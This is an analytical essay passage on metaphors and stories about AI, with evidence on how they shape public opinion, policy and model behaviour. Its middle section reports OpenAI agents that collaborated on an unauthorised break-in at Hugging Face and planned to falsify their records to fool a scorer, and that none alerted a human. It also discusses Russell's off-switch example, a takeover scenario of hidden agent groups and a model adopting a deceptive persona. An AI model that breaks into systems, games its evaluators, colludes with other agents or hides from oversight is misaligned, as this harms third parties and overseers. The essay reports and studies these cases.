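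In an online debate with LeCun and Zador, Russell gave a minimal version of the standard reply, in which a robot disables its off switch without valuing power or survival for their own sake. The robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is a probability *p* that somebody will switch it off on the way. If fetching the coffee is worth 1, leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 1 − *p*. Disabling the switch is worth 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty the designers set for doing so. The robot disables the switch whenever *p* is greater than *c*. If the designers didn't think about switches, *c* is zero, and even a one-in-a-million chance of being switched off is enough for the robot to disable the switch.

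LeCun answered that designers would have to be very stupid to leave such a safeguard out. In the formula, they can set *c* high. They would then have to do the same for locking the door, hiding from the person and every other action that protects the coffee. Russell's example refutes the claim that only a machine with a domineering temperament would resist control. But it assumes a machine that maximises a single number and understands that the switch matters. Researchers would need to test trained models to find out whether they behave like that, because the orangutan and coffee examples can't settle it.

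### A fear about companies

Ted Chiang thinks that when people in Silicon Valley fear superintelligent AI, they are really afraid of companies like their own. His 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News starts with Elon Musk's story of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies already behave this way, pursuing one goal with no thought for the consequences. When Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, he writes, "what it comes up with is no-holds-barred capitalism". He thinks both the imagined AI and the real companies lack insight, the ability to notice what one is doing and ask whether to go on.

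The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast that the cigarette maker Philip Morris is a better comparison for AI risk than *The Terminator*, according to *Followup on Terminator*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post's author had been arguing against comparisons of that kind because the threats they worry about most are existential.

Chiang may be right about where the fear comes from, but the fear could still be justified. His comparison can even support it. Tobacco companies employed ordinary people with ordinary motives, yet still misled the public for decades about a product that was killing customers. If we find it hard to restrain an organisation made of people, we can't assume that one made of software would be easier. A company's employees can also refuse orders, resign or give documents to a newspaper, and software might not have a similar check.

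Chiang's essay is most useful for bringing ownership and regulation back into the discussion. Someone who compares AI to a company is much more likely than someone who compares it to an alien or a new species to ask who owns it, who profits and which regulator is responsible.

### Technologies rather than agents

In a 2025 article in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans called large AI models "cultural and social technologies". They grouped the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people have learned. The price of copper, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them has to explain it. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot how to mend a tap gets a summary of what many plumbers have written.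 On this view, asking whether the model is cleverer than a plumber makes as little sense as asking whether a library is.

*Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) cites the writer Andersen, who compares text from ChatGPT to blood products, which may also combine contributions from a great many people.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as something like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the Internet. Factories took decades to reorganise themselves around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect habits, laws and safety rules to slow AI's adoption similarly. To control AI, they would rely largely on methods engineers already use, such as limiting what a system can access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it.

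In a 2024 article, also in *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was more concerned with what happens when people assume that an AI system has a mind. They give it exams written for humans and assume that a high mark means what it would mean for a student. They may also accept that a model "learns" from books as a reader does, which could help a company defend itself in a copyright case.

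Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, denies that AI systems act at all. He argues that acting requires an intention of one's own, an internal picture of the situation and a conscious decision, whereas an AI system gets its purposes from outside. ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question because its developers built in some randomness. He argues that it can't lie either, since a liar has to know the truth and deliberately depart from it. Rehak wants people to direct their complaints to the organisations that build and use these systems, because those organisations do have interests and can know the truth.

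Rehak is right about where to send complaints, and they should go there whether or not the software counts as an agent. But his definition of an agent is too demanding for questions of safety. A chess program makes no conscious decisions, but it will still find a way to trap your queen. Someone deciding what to give a system access to needs to know whether it keeps trying different means until it gets a result, and current systems often do. Getting its purposes from outside doesn't show that a system isn't an agent, since soldiers get their orders from outside too.

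The library comparison fits a chatbot that answers a question about taps better than it fits a model that runs programs for days. Bureaucracy, one of Farrell and his colleagues' own examples of a social technology, is less reassuring than the others because bureaucracies also pursue policies, cover up mistakes and outlast the people who set them up.

### Monster, parrot, actor or ghost?

People who work with language models have made up images of their own, which disagree about how strange the models are.

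In December 2022, a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew OpenAI's GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless mass of eyes from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. A second drawing showed the same monster after post-training, wearing a small smiling mask. AI researchers took up the picture as a half-serious joke. It presents the polite assistant as a thin cover over something inhuman. Lovecraft's shoggoths are also artificial servants. An older race made them to do its labour, but they rebelled, and they speak only by imitating their former masters.

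The rival image is of a machine that only imitates. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which joins word sequences according to probability and "without any reference to meaning". Rehak agrees, and adds that a language model can't, strictly speaking, make mistakes, because it only reproduces how words go together in its source texts.

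The researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. They illustrated this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A language model may answer consistently for twenty turns without having chosen an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object, then returns to the same point and asks again, it can name a different one that fits the same answers. Similarly, the character it plays in a conversation could still turn out to be any of several. Shanahan's group didn't think role-playing made the systems safe, because a model playing someone desperate to survive can do real damage if it has access to email and a bank account.

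Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AI companies are making ghosts rather than animals. Evolution gives an animal a body, hunger and fear before it learns anything. A language model starts by learning to imitate documents that people have written, so it retains many traces of those people but has not lived as they did.

| Image | What lies underneath | What it leads us to expect |
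|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth in a mask | Something inhuman, with manners added later | Under unusual pressure, the manners fail and the behaviour makes little sense to us |
| Stochastic parrot | Patterns of words, with no grasp of meaning | Fluent text that breaks down when it has to work in the world |
| Role-player | No fixed character | Behaviour that follows from the part the situation suggests |
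| Ghost | A residue of human writing | Humanlike talk, with gaps where a body, a memory or a life would have helped |

An earlier case shows what can happen when people have none of these images in mind. In May 2023, as Gupta and colleagues recount, a teacher at Texas A&M University pasted his students' work into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written it. ChatGPT said that it had, but it also claims to have written famous passages of *Crime and Punishment*. The teacher believed it, and several final-year students were told they couldn't graduate. He had imagined ChatGPT as somebody who remembers their own work. Of these images, role-play would have helped him most, because a model playing an obliging assistant can plausibly answer yes when shown a fluent essay and asked "Did you write this?"

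Language models are partly familiar and partly alien. They learn from human writing, but no person has learned to talk by reading trillions of words before having a conversation, or held ten thousand conversations at once.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that require a model to break into software through a particular weakness and bring back hidden data as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of copies, or agents, each supposed to work alone. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account.

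Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. "OH MY GOD!" one wrote in its reasoning. "We've found other agents!" About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

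Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any exercise, so they already had the answers. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had got their answer and reject it if they had cheated. They mainly hoped to find out at Hugging Face how this scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

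METR used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
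| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60 of them. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, so the exact figures are less reliable than their order.

The agents often noted that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious. A third asked the board's permission to email a researcher for access to some data. A fourth vetoed the email as social engineering, although they were working from a computer that agents had broken into. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

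Agents also asked each other to run experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own exercise. One organiser told a volunteer to go ahead if it would accept "permadeath". Another agent, with much of its budget left, agreed to such a request after reasoning that its own prospects were nearly worthless anyway. METR saw no sign of agents benefiting from others' work without contributing, and saw very few explicit trades.

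The collaboration was often clumsy. One agent announced a plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally impersonated another agent. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. By then the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

This account warrants caution. OpenAI chose the period, agreed on the questions, and could remove any information that wasn't public, though METR says it has marked all the important removals. OpenAI's own model did most of the analysis, and METR admits it would have had difficulty noticing if that model had misled it. One reader who commented on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the terms and asked for the kind of access and independence that air-crash investigators have.

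### Which framings does the attack fit?

The agents attacked a real company without anyone's permission, so the threat framing was accurate enough for Hugging Face's engineers. But the story of rebellion doesn't explain well why the attack happened. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to become masters like Čapek's robots. They tried to falsify their own records to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. The invasion framing fits no better, because invaders bring their own goals, and the agents' goals came from an exercise people had set and training people had designed.

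The old stories about literal orders are a little more accurate. As with Speedy, the trouble arose because the machine was working towards something different from what people meant. But unlike the sorcerer's broom, which doesn't know that the bath is full, the agents understood the intended method well enough to plan how to fake it.

METR's report gives some support to both Pinker's and Russell's views about motives. Hardly any of the behavior it describes resembles an alpha male's. But two-thirds of the agents in the sample showed interest in gaining computers or login details, which would be useful for almost any plan. Like Russell's coffee robot, they did so without any apparent love of power.

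When the agents found each other, they started helping at once, even though they had no way of checking who was writing. Liu's dark forest predicts nearly the opposite. They weren't strangers in Liu's sense, though, since many were copies of the same model working on the same sort of exercise. When impersonation became a worry, some began signing their messages with a code that others could verify. Proposals to trade with AI may also need adjustment, because these agents helped each other without getting anything in return.

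Thinking of AI as a free worker would have given no one a reason to expect a break-in at another firm. The incident is also hard to describe in Rehak's terms, as design decisions plus randomness and error. The agents divided up work, changed plans when something failed, and distinguished what they had done from what they were trying to make the scorer believe. Hugging Face would have needed the same defences even if we called this "behaviour" and kept the word "action" for people.

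Still, seeing AI as a technology explains a good part of what happened. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives the personal view of one of the investigators. One commenter asked what had stopped OpenAI from running the tests on machines with no connection to the Internet or to each other. Another doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, and suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise the remedy of limiting what a system can reach, and Chiang would ask why the company hadn't applied it.

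Of the images of language models, the parrot fits worst, because text that only sounded like a break-in would not have given access to anything. The shoggoth fits only slightly better, because the behavior that appeared under pressure was excitable, sociable and worried about marks rather than alien. "Permadeath" is a word from computer games, and an agent that finds a busy message board and starts volunteering for jobs could well be playing a part it knows from human forums. The ghost and the role-player both fit this behavior.

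The four images fit one other detail less well. The agents worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their actions but ignored their written reasoning, where many had set out the plan to cheat, though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. A human cheat would be unlikely to falsify one and leave the other in view. METR isn't sure why the agents did. One of its guesses is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they may have learned to act as if no one scores it. If so, the behavior comes from how the models were scored in training, which none of the four images shows.

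Cotra had expected to find agents stealing answers. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident now feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She argues that if agents like these set out to deceive people rather than a scorer, they might keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, recruit newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company's work. She thinks agents may be able to set up such a group in about six months. No scale exists for measuring "halfway", and the agents in July hadn't shown the lasting aim that her scenario requires. But agents whose time was running out did pass their projects on to agents that had just started, so the group's work continued after individual agents stopped.

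One LessWrong reader responded to METR's findings much as Carlsmith might, wanting to know the name of the agent that refused to join the attack so that people could honour and remember virtuous agents. But that agent may have been a copy of the same model as some that joined, so it is hard to say which of them the honour would belong to.

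## Do stories and metaphors change what people think and decide about AI?

A misleading comparison does little harm if nobody acts on it. Showing that these framings matter requires evidence that people hold such images of AI, that the images change their judgements, and that the changed judgements alter policy. Surveys can show which images people hold, and experiments can test whether an image changes a judgement. For policy we have only individual cases, and we can't know what would have been decided in them without a particular film or slogan.

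### What people say AI is like

The best evidence on how people picture AI comes from the American study that Nerlich's survey described. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues recruited about 1,000 people a month for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and asked each to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain why. After removing unusable answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors. The table shows twelve of them.

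| AI is like… | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | 10% | No clear change |
| A brain | 10% | No clear change |
| A search engine | 9% | Less common |
| An assistant | 8% | More common |
| A robot | 8% | More common |
| A computer | 7% | Less common |
| A genie or fortune-teller | 4% | No clear change |
| A child | 4% | More common |
| A teacher | 3% | More common |
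| A friend | 2% | More common |
| A god | 1% | More common |
| A thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

None of the 20 groups is about aliens, a second species or slaves. The group for living things mostly contains plants and ecosystems. Some people mentioned the Terminator when they compared AI to a robot, but far more thought of calculators and librarians. So Americans don't usually come up with the images that writers on AI risk argue over, though they could still respond to the alien comparison if somebody else made it.

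The share of metaphors that treated AI as human rose by 34% over the period. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues had a language model judge whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". They scored warmth and competence by comparing each answer with lists of words associated with those qualities. Warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. These scores are fairly rough. For example, "It grinds my gears" counted as warm. But such errors should matter less in averages over thousands of answers.

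People's metaphors for AI varied by gender, race and age. Women and non-binary people described AI in more human terms than men did, but as less warm and less competent, and they trusted it less. People of colour were more likely than White people to compare AI to a genie or a god, and they trusted it more, which surprised the researchers. People over 38 were more likely than younger people to call AI a friend, and they trusted it more, though their metaphors made it sound less competent.

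People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. Age, gender, race, the date and how much people used AI together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Which of the 20 metaphors a person chose explained another 3%, and how warm, competent and human the metaphor made AI sound explained a further 6%. The figures for willingness to use AI were slightly lower. But someone may call AI a friend because she already trusts it, and Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show which came first. Everyone also gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so thinking of AI as a thief may have affected their answers.

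Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's earlier UK survey about eight hopes and fears found a more anxious public. When asked what AI was, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition and 25% said it meant robots. Respondents also tended to feel that they had no influence over how AI developed, because companies or governments would decide, or because technology would advance whatever anyone did. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, as the British one took place before ChatGPT and asked people to react to futures that the researchers had written. Their findings can also both be true, since someone can use a chatbot as a sort of friendly search engine and still dread the future described in a survey.

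### Can one word change a policy preference?

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The statistics were the same for everyone, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others proposed reforms such as better schools. Most students said the statistics had influenced them, and only 15 said the metaphor had.

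In their next experiment, the two reports differed by only one word, and the gap was nearly as large (71% and 54%). Another group thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. This made no difference to what they proposed, so the word alone isn't enough. The metaphor seems to work by changing what kind of problem people take crime to be. Which metaphor people read affected the issues they chose to investigate when it came in the first sentence of the report, but not when it came in the last. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), by the same two researchers, reported an effect even on people who couldn't remember the metaphor.

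Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then ran four experiments, none of which found an effect of the metaphor. They added a version of the report that called crime a problem, and in two experiments they also asked for people's views before they read it. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they saw. The first three experiments had only about 250 people each, which gave them little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. In that experiment, enforcement was the first choice of 53% of people when the report called crime a beast, 55% when it called crime a virus, and 56% when it called crime a problem.

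Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), tracing the disagreement to one of the five policy options, neighbourhood watch schemes. Both teams had counted these as enforcement, but a new group of people the pair surveyed in 2014 rated them as closer to social reform. After reclassifying that one option, Thibodeau and Boroditsky also found an effect in the largest of the experiments by Steen and colleagues.

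Researchers who reclassify an answer after seeing the data can easily find an effect that isn't there, so a separate experiment is better evidence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran one in which 521 people chose only between street patrols and school reform, and the metaphor again made a difference. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016) also found an effect. The effect is probably real, but it is modest and can disappear when researchers change a detail. Two earlier experiments with the five policies gave effect sizes of 0.17 and 0.15, which would mean gaps of about 17 and 15 percentage points between two equal groups whose answers were otherwise evenly split.

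Comparing AI to an alien may affect people less consistently than comparing crime to a beast. Before the first experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 28 people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then cage or kill it, so a reader who accepts that crime is a beast knows what to do. Some people would send soldiers to meet an alien visitor and others would send a linguist, so hearing that AI is an alien could push two readers in opposite directions. An experiment that only compared averages might miss the effect because these responses could cancel out.

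### What happens when the subject is AI?

The most recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tests the common complaint that writing about AI as if it were a person misleads the public. In it, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers rewrote each article in two versions, one that described AI as if it were a person and one that did not. For example, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" in the first version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the second. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and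 whether AI is good for society.

The wording made no substantial difference. The researchers used Bayes factors to compare the hypotheses that wording matters and that it doesn't. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of "no difference" means the results are three times as probable if wording makes no difference as they are if it does, so someone who began with even odds should become 75% confident that it makes none. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured "no difference" and the other was inconclusive. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, where only seven measures favoured "no difference".

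Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI, and afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. They didn't become more inclined to blame developers. The results were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI changed, although much of such warnings is about that risk. This part of the study is less reliable than the main comparison because it had no control group and asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading. Even so, people seem to have reacted more to what the articles claimed than to whether they described AI with human verbs. Hou and colleagues add that one sitting can't show what years of such language might do.

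Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did find an effect. They showed people either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Then 470 people rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental abilities. People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for thinking and emotion, but hardly anyone in any group believed that a language model could have bodily experiences such as feeling tired. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five abilities mentioned in the video, so people had drawn conclusions of their own, much as Lakoff and Johnson's account would predict.

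These two experiments are compatible because Chen's videos did more than change a few verbs. The companion video made a claim about what language models are, describing them as possible social partners with intentions of their own. Readers have seen the word "thinks" in articles about computers for decades, so they may hardly notice when a writer applies it to a model.

The companion video also made people see language models as more human, but it didn't make them trust the models' answers more. Their trust averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among people who saw the tool video. We might have expected roughly the opposite from Cheng's survey, where friendly, human images went with more trust. Perhaps people who already trust AI call it a friend, or perhaps trusting a friend is different from trusting a friend's facts. Either way, the survey doesn't show that a company can win trust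 by calling its product a companion.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and again found that the companion video raised people's estimates of the models' mental abilities. This time people also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. One said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the authorities had banned diving there. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to go along with contradictory answers. This is one of the few results about how people use AI rather than what they say about it.

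An earlier experiment also found that an impressive description can make people like an AI assistant less. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had 260 people work with what they believed was an AI assistant. A hidden person wrote its replies without knowing which description the user had seen. Some users read a metaphor that suggested little competence, such as a toddler, and others read one that suggested a lot, such as an experienced butler. Users liked the assistant better, and were more willing to use it again, when the metaphor had led them to expect less competence. In a further study, though, people were keener to try an assistant that sounded competent. A company could therefore attract customers with a metaphor that leaves them disappointed once they use the assistant.

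In a 2018 survey experiment, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied whether fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to these weapons, but mentioning such films in the survey question had little effect on answers by itself. The link with film-watching could mean that years of stories affect people in a way that one reminder doesn't, or that people who choose those films already differed from other people. The survey can't separate these two explanations.

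### The president who watched *WarGames*

Maas argues that metaphors can affect every stage of policymaking, but the best-documented case involves a film. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles. He starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer nearly launches a real war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later, he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like it could happen. Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

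The film clearly prompted the president's question, which set officials to work, but there might have been a directive without it. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had been warning about break-ins to shared computers since 1967. In the summer of 1983, investigators also caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The film's writers had consulted Ware, so part of what Reagan watched as entertainment was a warning that Ware had failed to get across for sixteen years.

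Reagan's officials also acted on only part of the story. *WarGames* is about a stranger who gets into a computer and about generals who hand decisions over to a machine that can't tell a game from a war. The directive dealt with intruders. Officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Agency already understood that problem and wanted authority to act on it. The film got them the president's attention, but those officials decided what the policy would address.

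A similar story about President Joe Biden is weaker evidence. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press in 2023 that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that if he wasn't already worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI that autumn. But his staff had been working on AI policy for months, so the film may only have confirmed what he had heard in briefings.

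### Frankenstein in a resolution

The European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on robotics opens by citing Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Prague and Čapek's robots as examples of people's fantasies about building intelligent machines. It later says that Asimov's laws should be read as addressed to the designers, makers and operators of robots, because the laws cannot be converted into computer code.

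This shows that the politicians had these stories in mind, or at least thought them a good way to begin. But it is hard to find anything in the proposals that came from the stories. Most of the resolution is about practical matters such as insurance, self-driving cars and who pays when a robot injures someone. Members could have supported a compulsory insurance scheme without knowing any of the stories.

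The most likely exception is the suggestion that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against this idea, partly because they thought it reflected a view of robots distorted by science fiction. They may have been right, since the proposal treats a robot as a separate individual who could answer for its actions, as stories do. But the idea could also have come from company law, since lawyers already treat companies as persons and the resolution raised it as one of several ways to settle claims for damages. Parliament was only asking the European Commission to consider the idea, and the Commission didn't take it up. In 2020, Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

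### Two names for the same talks

Governments also choose frames deliberately. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Axios and Reuters reported that the US government said both sides had agreed to the term, while the Chinese government said it valued the US's use of it. According to The Express Tribune, China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

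The two names suggest different subjects. Talks about superintelligence seem to concern a future machine more capable than either country, which might be a shared danger or a prize they are competing for. Talks about AI could equally cover chips, faked videos or software that companies already sell. The disagreement shows that at least one of the governments cared what the talks were called, but not that the name affected what they agreed, because both names refer to the same arrangement. Each government may have picked the name that suited what it already wanted to discuss, so even if American officials later concentrate on loss of control and Chinese officials on trade in chips, that won't show that the names caused the difference.

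### Replacing the Terminator

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI and other technologies, has complained that news coverage of its work always came with a picture of the Terminator. The picture suggests that the danger is a robot that hates people. Much of the institute's work is about software that pursues the wrong goal without hating anyone, or weapons that do exactly what their owners want. Readers who have seen the film may conclude from the picture that the subject isn't serious.

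The institute has tried to replace it with other stories. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with Russell, who showed it at a United Nations meeting on weapons in Geneva. In the film, a company shows off tiny drones that recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge, and unknown attackers then use them to murder politicians and students. The film is about who buys the drones and gives them targets, since the drones never rebel. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, objected that the film was sensational and left out the defences that armies would develop. The Geneva meeting ended with an agreement to keep talking, not a ban. Delegates had already been discussing these weapons for several years, and it is hard to tell whether the film changed any government's position.

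In 2022, the institute offered $100,000 in prizes for hopeful stories about the year 2045. Entrants had to describe a world in which AI with general human abilities had existed for at least five years and life was going well, and to explain how people had got there. This history makes the stories more useful than a simple picture of paradise, because readers can judge whether each step is likely. But the rules required a good ending, so the winning entries are no better as forecasts than *The Terminator*. Researchers could test whether the entries change readers' minds by giving one group a winning entry, another a story about a robot war and a third neither, then asking all three the same questions a few months later.

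## Do stories about AI change how AI systems behave?

Companies train language models on the same novels, film scripts and news reports that shape what people expect of AI. A story in which a ship's computer kills the crew could therefore affect a real system without changing any reader's mind. Researchers can test this more directly than they can test the effect of *WarGames* on a president, because they can train one copy of a model with such text and another without it.

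### How a description could turn into behaviour

The proposed mechanism has four steps.

1. Some of the text used in pretraining is about AI, so the model learns what "an AI" tends to do when, for example, somebody is about to switch it off.
2. Post-training, or just an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant", gets the model to produce the words and actions of a character who is an AI.
3. In situations that post-training covered well, the model does what its developers trained it to do.
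4. In other situations, it falls back on whatever its training text makes likely for an AI in that position.

Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a small experiment that illustrates the first two steps. Researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they later told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. The model had combined two descriptions of a chatbot and then behaved as they described.

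An example with invented numbers shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose a model's training text makes a harmful act 40% likely whenever post-training hasn't settled what to do. If post-training settles 99% of the situations that come up in ordinary chats, the model does harm in 0.4% of them. If a company uses the same model to run its email, where post-training settles only half the situations, the figure rises to 20%. Developers can lower it by post-training the model on more situations of that kind or by changing the training text to reduce the 40%, and researchers have tried both.

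### A blank character and a cast of characters

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named the idea "self-fulfilling misalignment". His post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) argues that a model trained to predict a blog post about AI's bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. He had noticed that researchers were finding misbehaviour suspiciously like what people had predicted online. The predictions might have been right, researchers might be finding only what they look for, or the models might have learned the behaviour from the predictions. Turner told *Transformer* that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

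A few months later, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, asked where a chatbot's character comes from. When researchers first wanted a pretrained model to play a helpful AI assistant, hardly any such assistants existed, so the training text contained almost nothing about how one would talk or what it would care about. The model had to continue a script whose main character was nearly blank. According to a reader's summary in *Jan's Shortform*, the character fills out as text about each AI ends up in the training data for the next one. The essay concludes, according to the same summary, that AI safety researchers are foolish to fill the Internet with arguments that AI will be murderous. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that he agreed with nearly everything in the essay except the idea that talking about future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

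*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, gives a more general account. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, someone who talks to a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing, much as in Shanahan's image of role-play. If this is right, it matters which AI characters appear in the training text, so the paper recommends adding good ones. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

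While training Claude 4, Anthropic had already found that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own studies. According to its report on the model, this probably happened because the model had trained on transcripts that the researchers had published. One reader of Turner's post pointed out that the model mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company from the study's invented scenario. This is unusually clear evidence of where a behaviour came from, since the model could hardly have learned that name anywhere else. However, the persona came from safety research rather than science fiction, and Anthropic removed the behaviour with further training.

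Transformer also mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested in over 80% of some evaluations, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. This is a weaker example because Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on thousands of invented tests of roughly this kind, so the increase may have had little to do with what people write about AI.

### Four models with different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of one model from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the models companies sell, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Each cost about $35,000 to train, cheap enough for researchers to train several and compare them.

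The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, Tice and colleagues used a list of keywords to remove text about AI. The filter dropped any document that mentioned HAL 9000, Skynet, OpenAI, MIRI or "large language models", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". It removed about 9% of the pretraining text, and the researchers replaced this with other documents from the same collection. The removed documents included a news report about a public discussion of military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking.

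The third and fourth versions kept all the ordinary text and added extra documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Other language models wrote these on request as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. In one set, an AI in a high-stakes situation does the wrong thing, and in the other it does the right thing and explains why.

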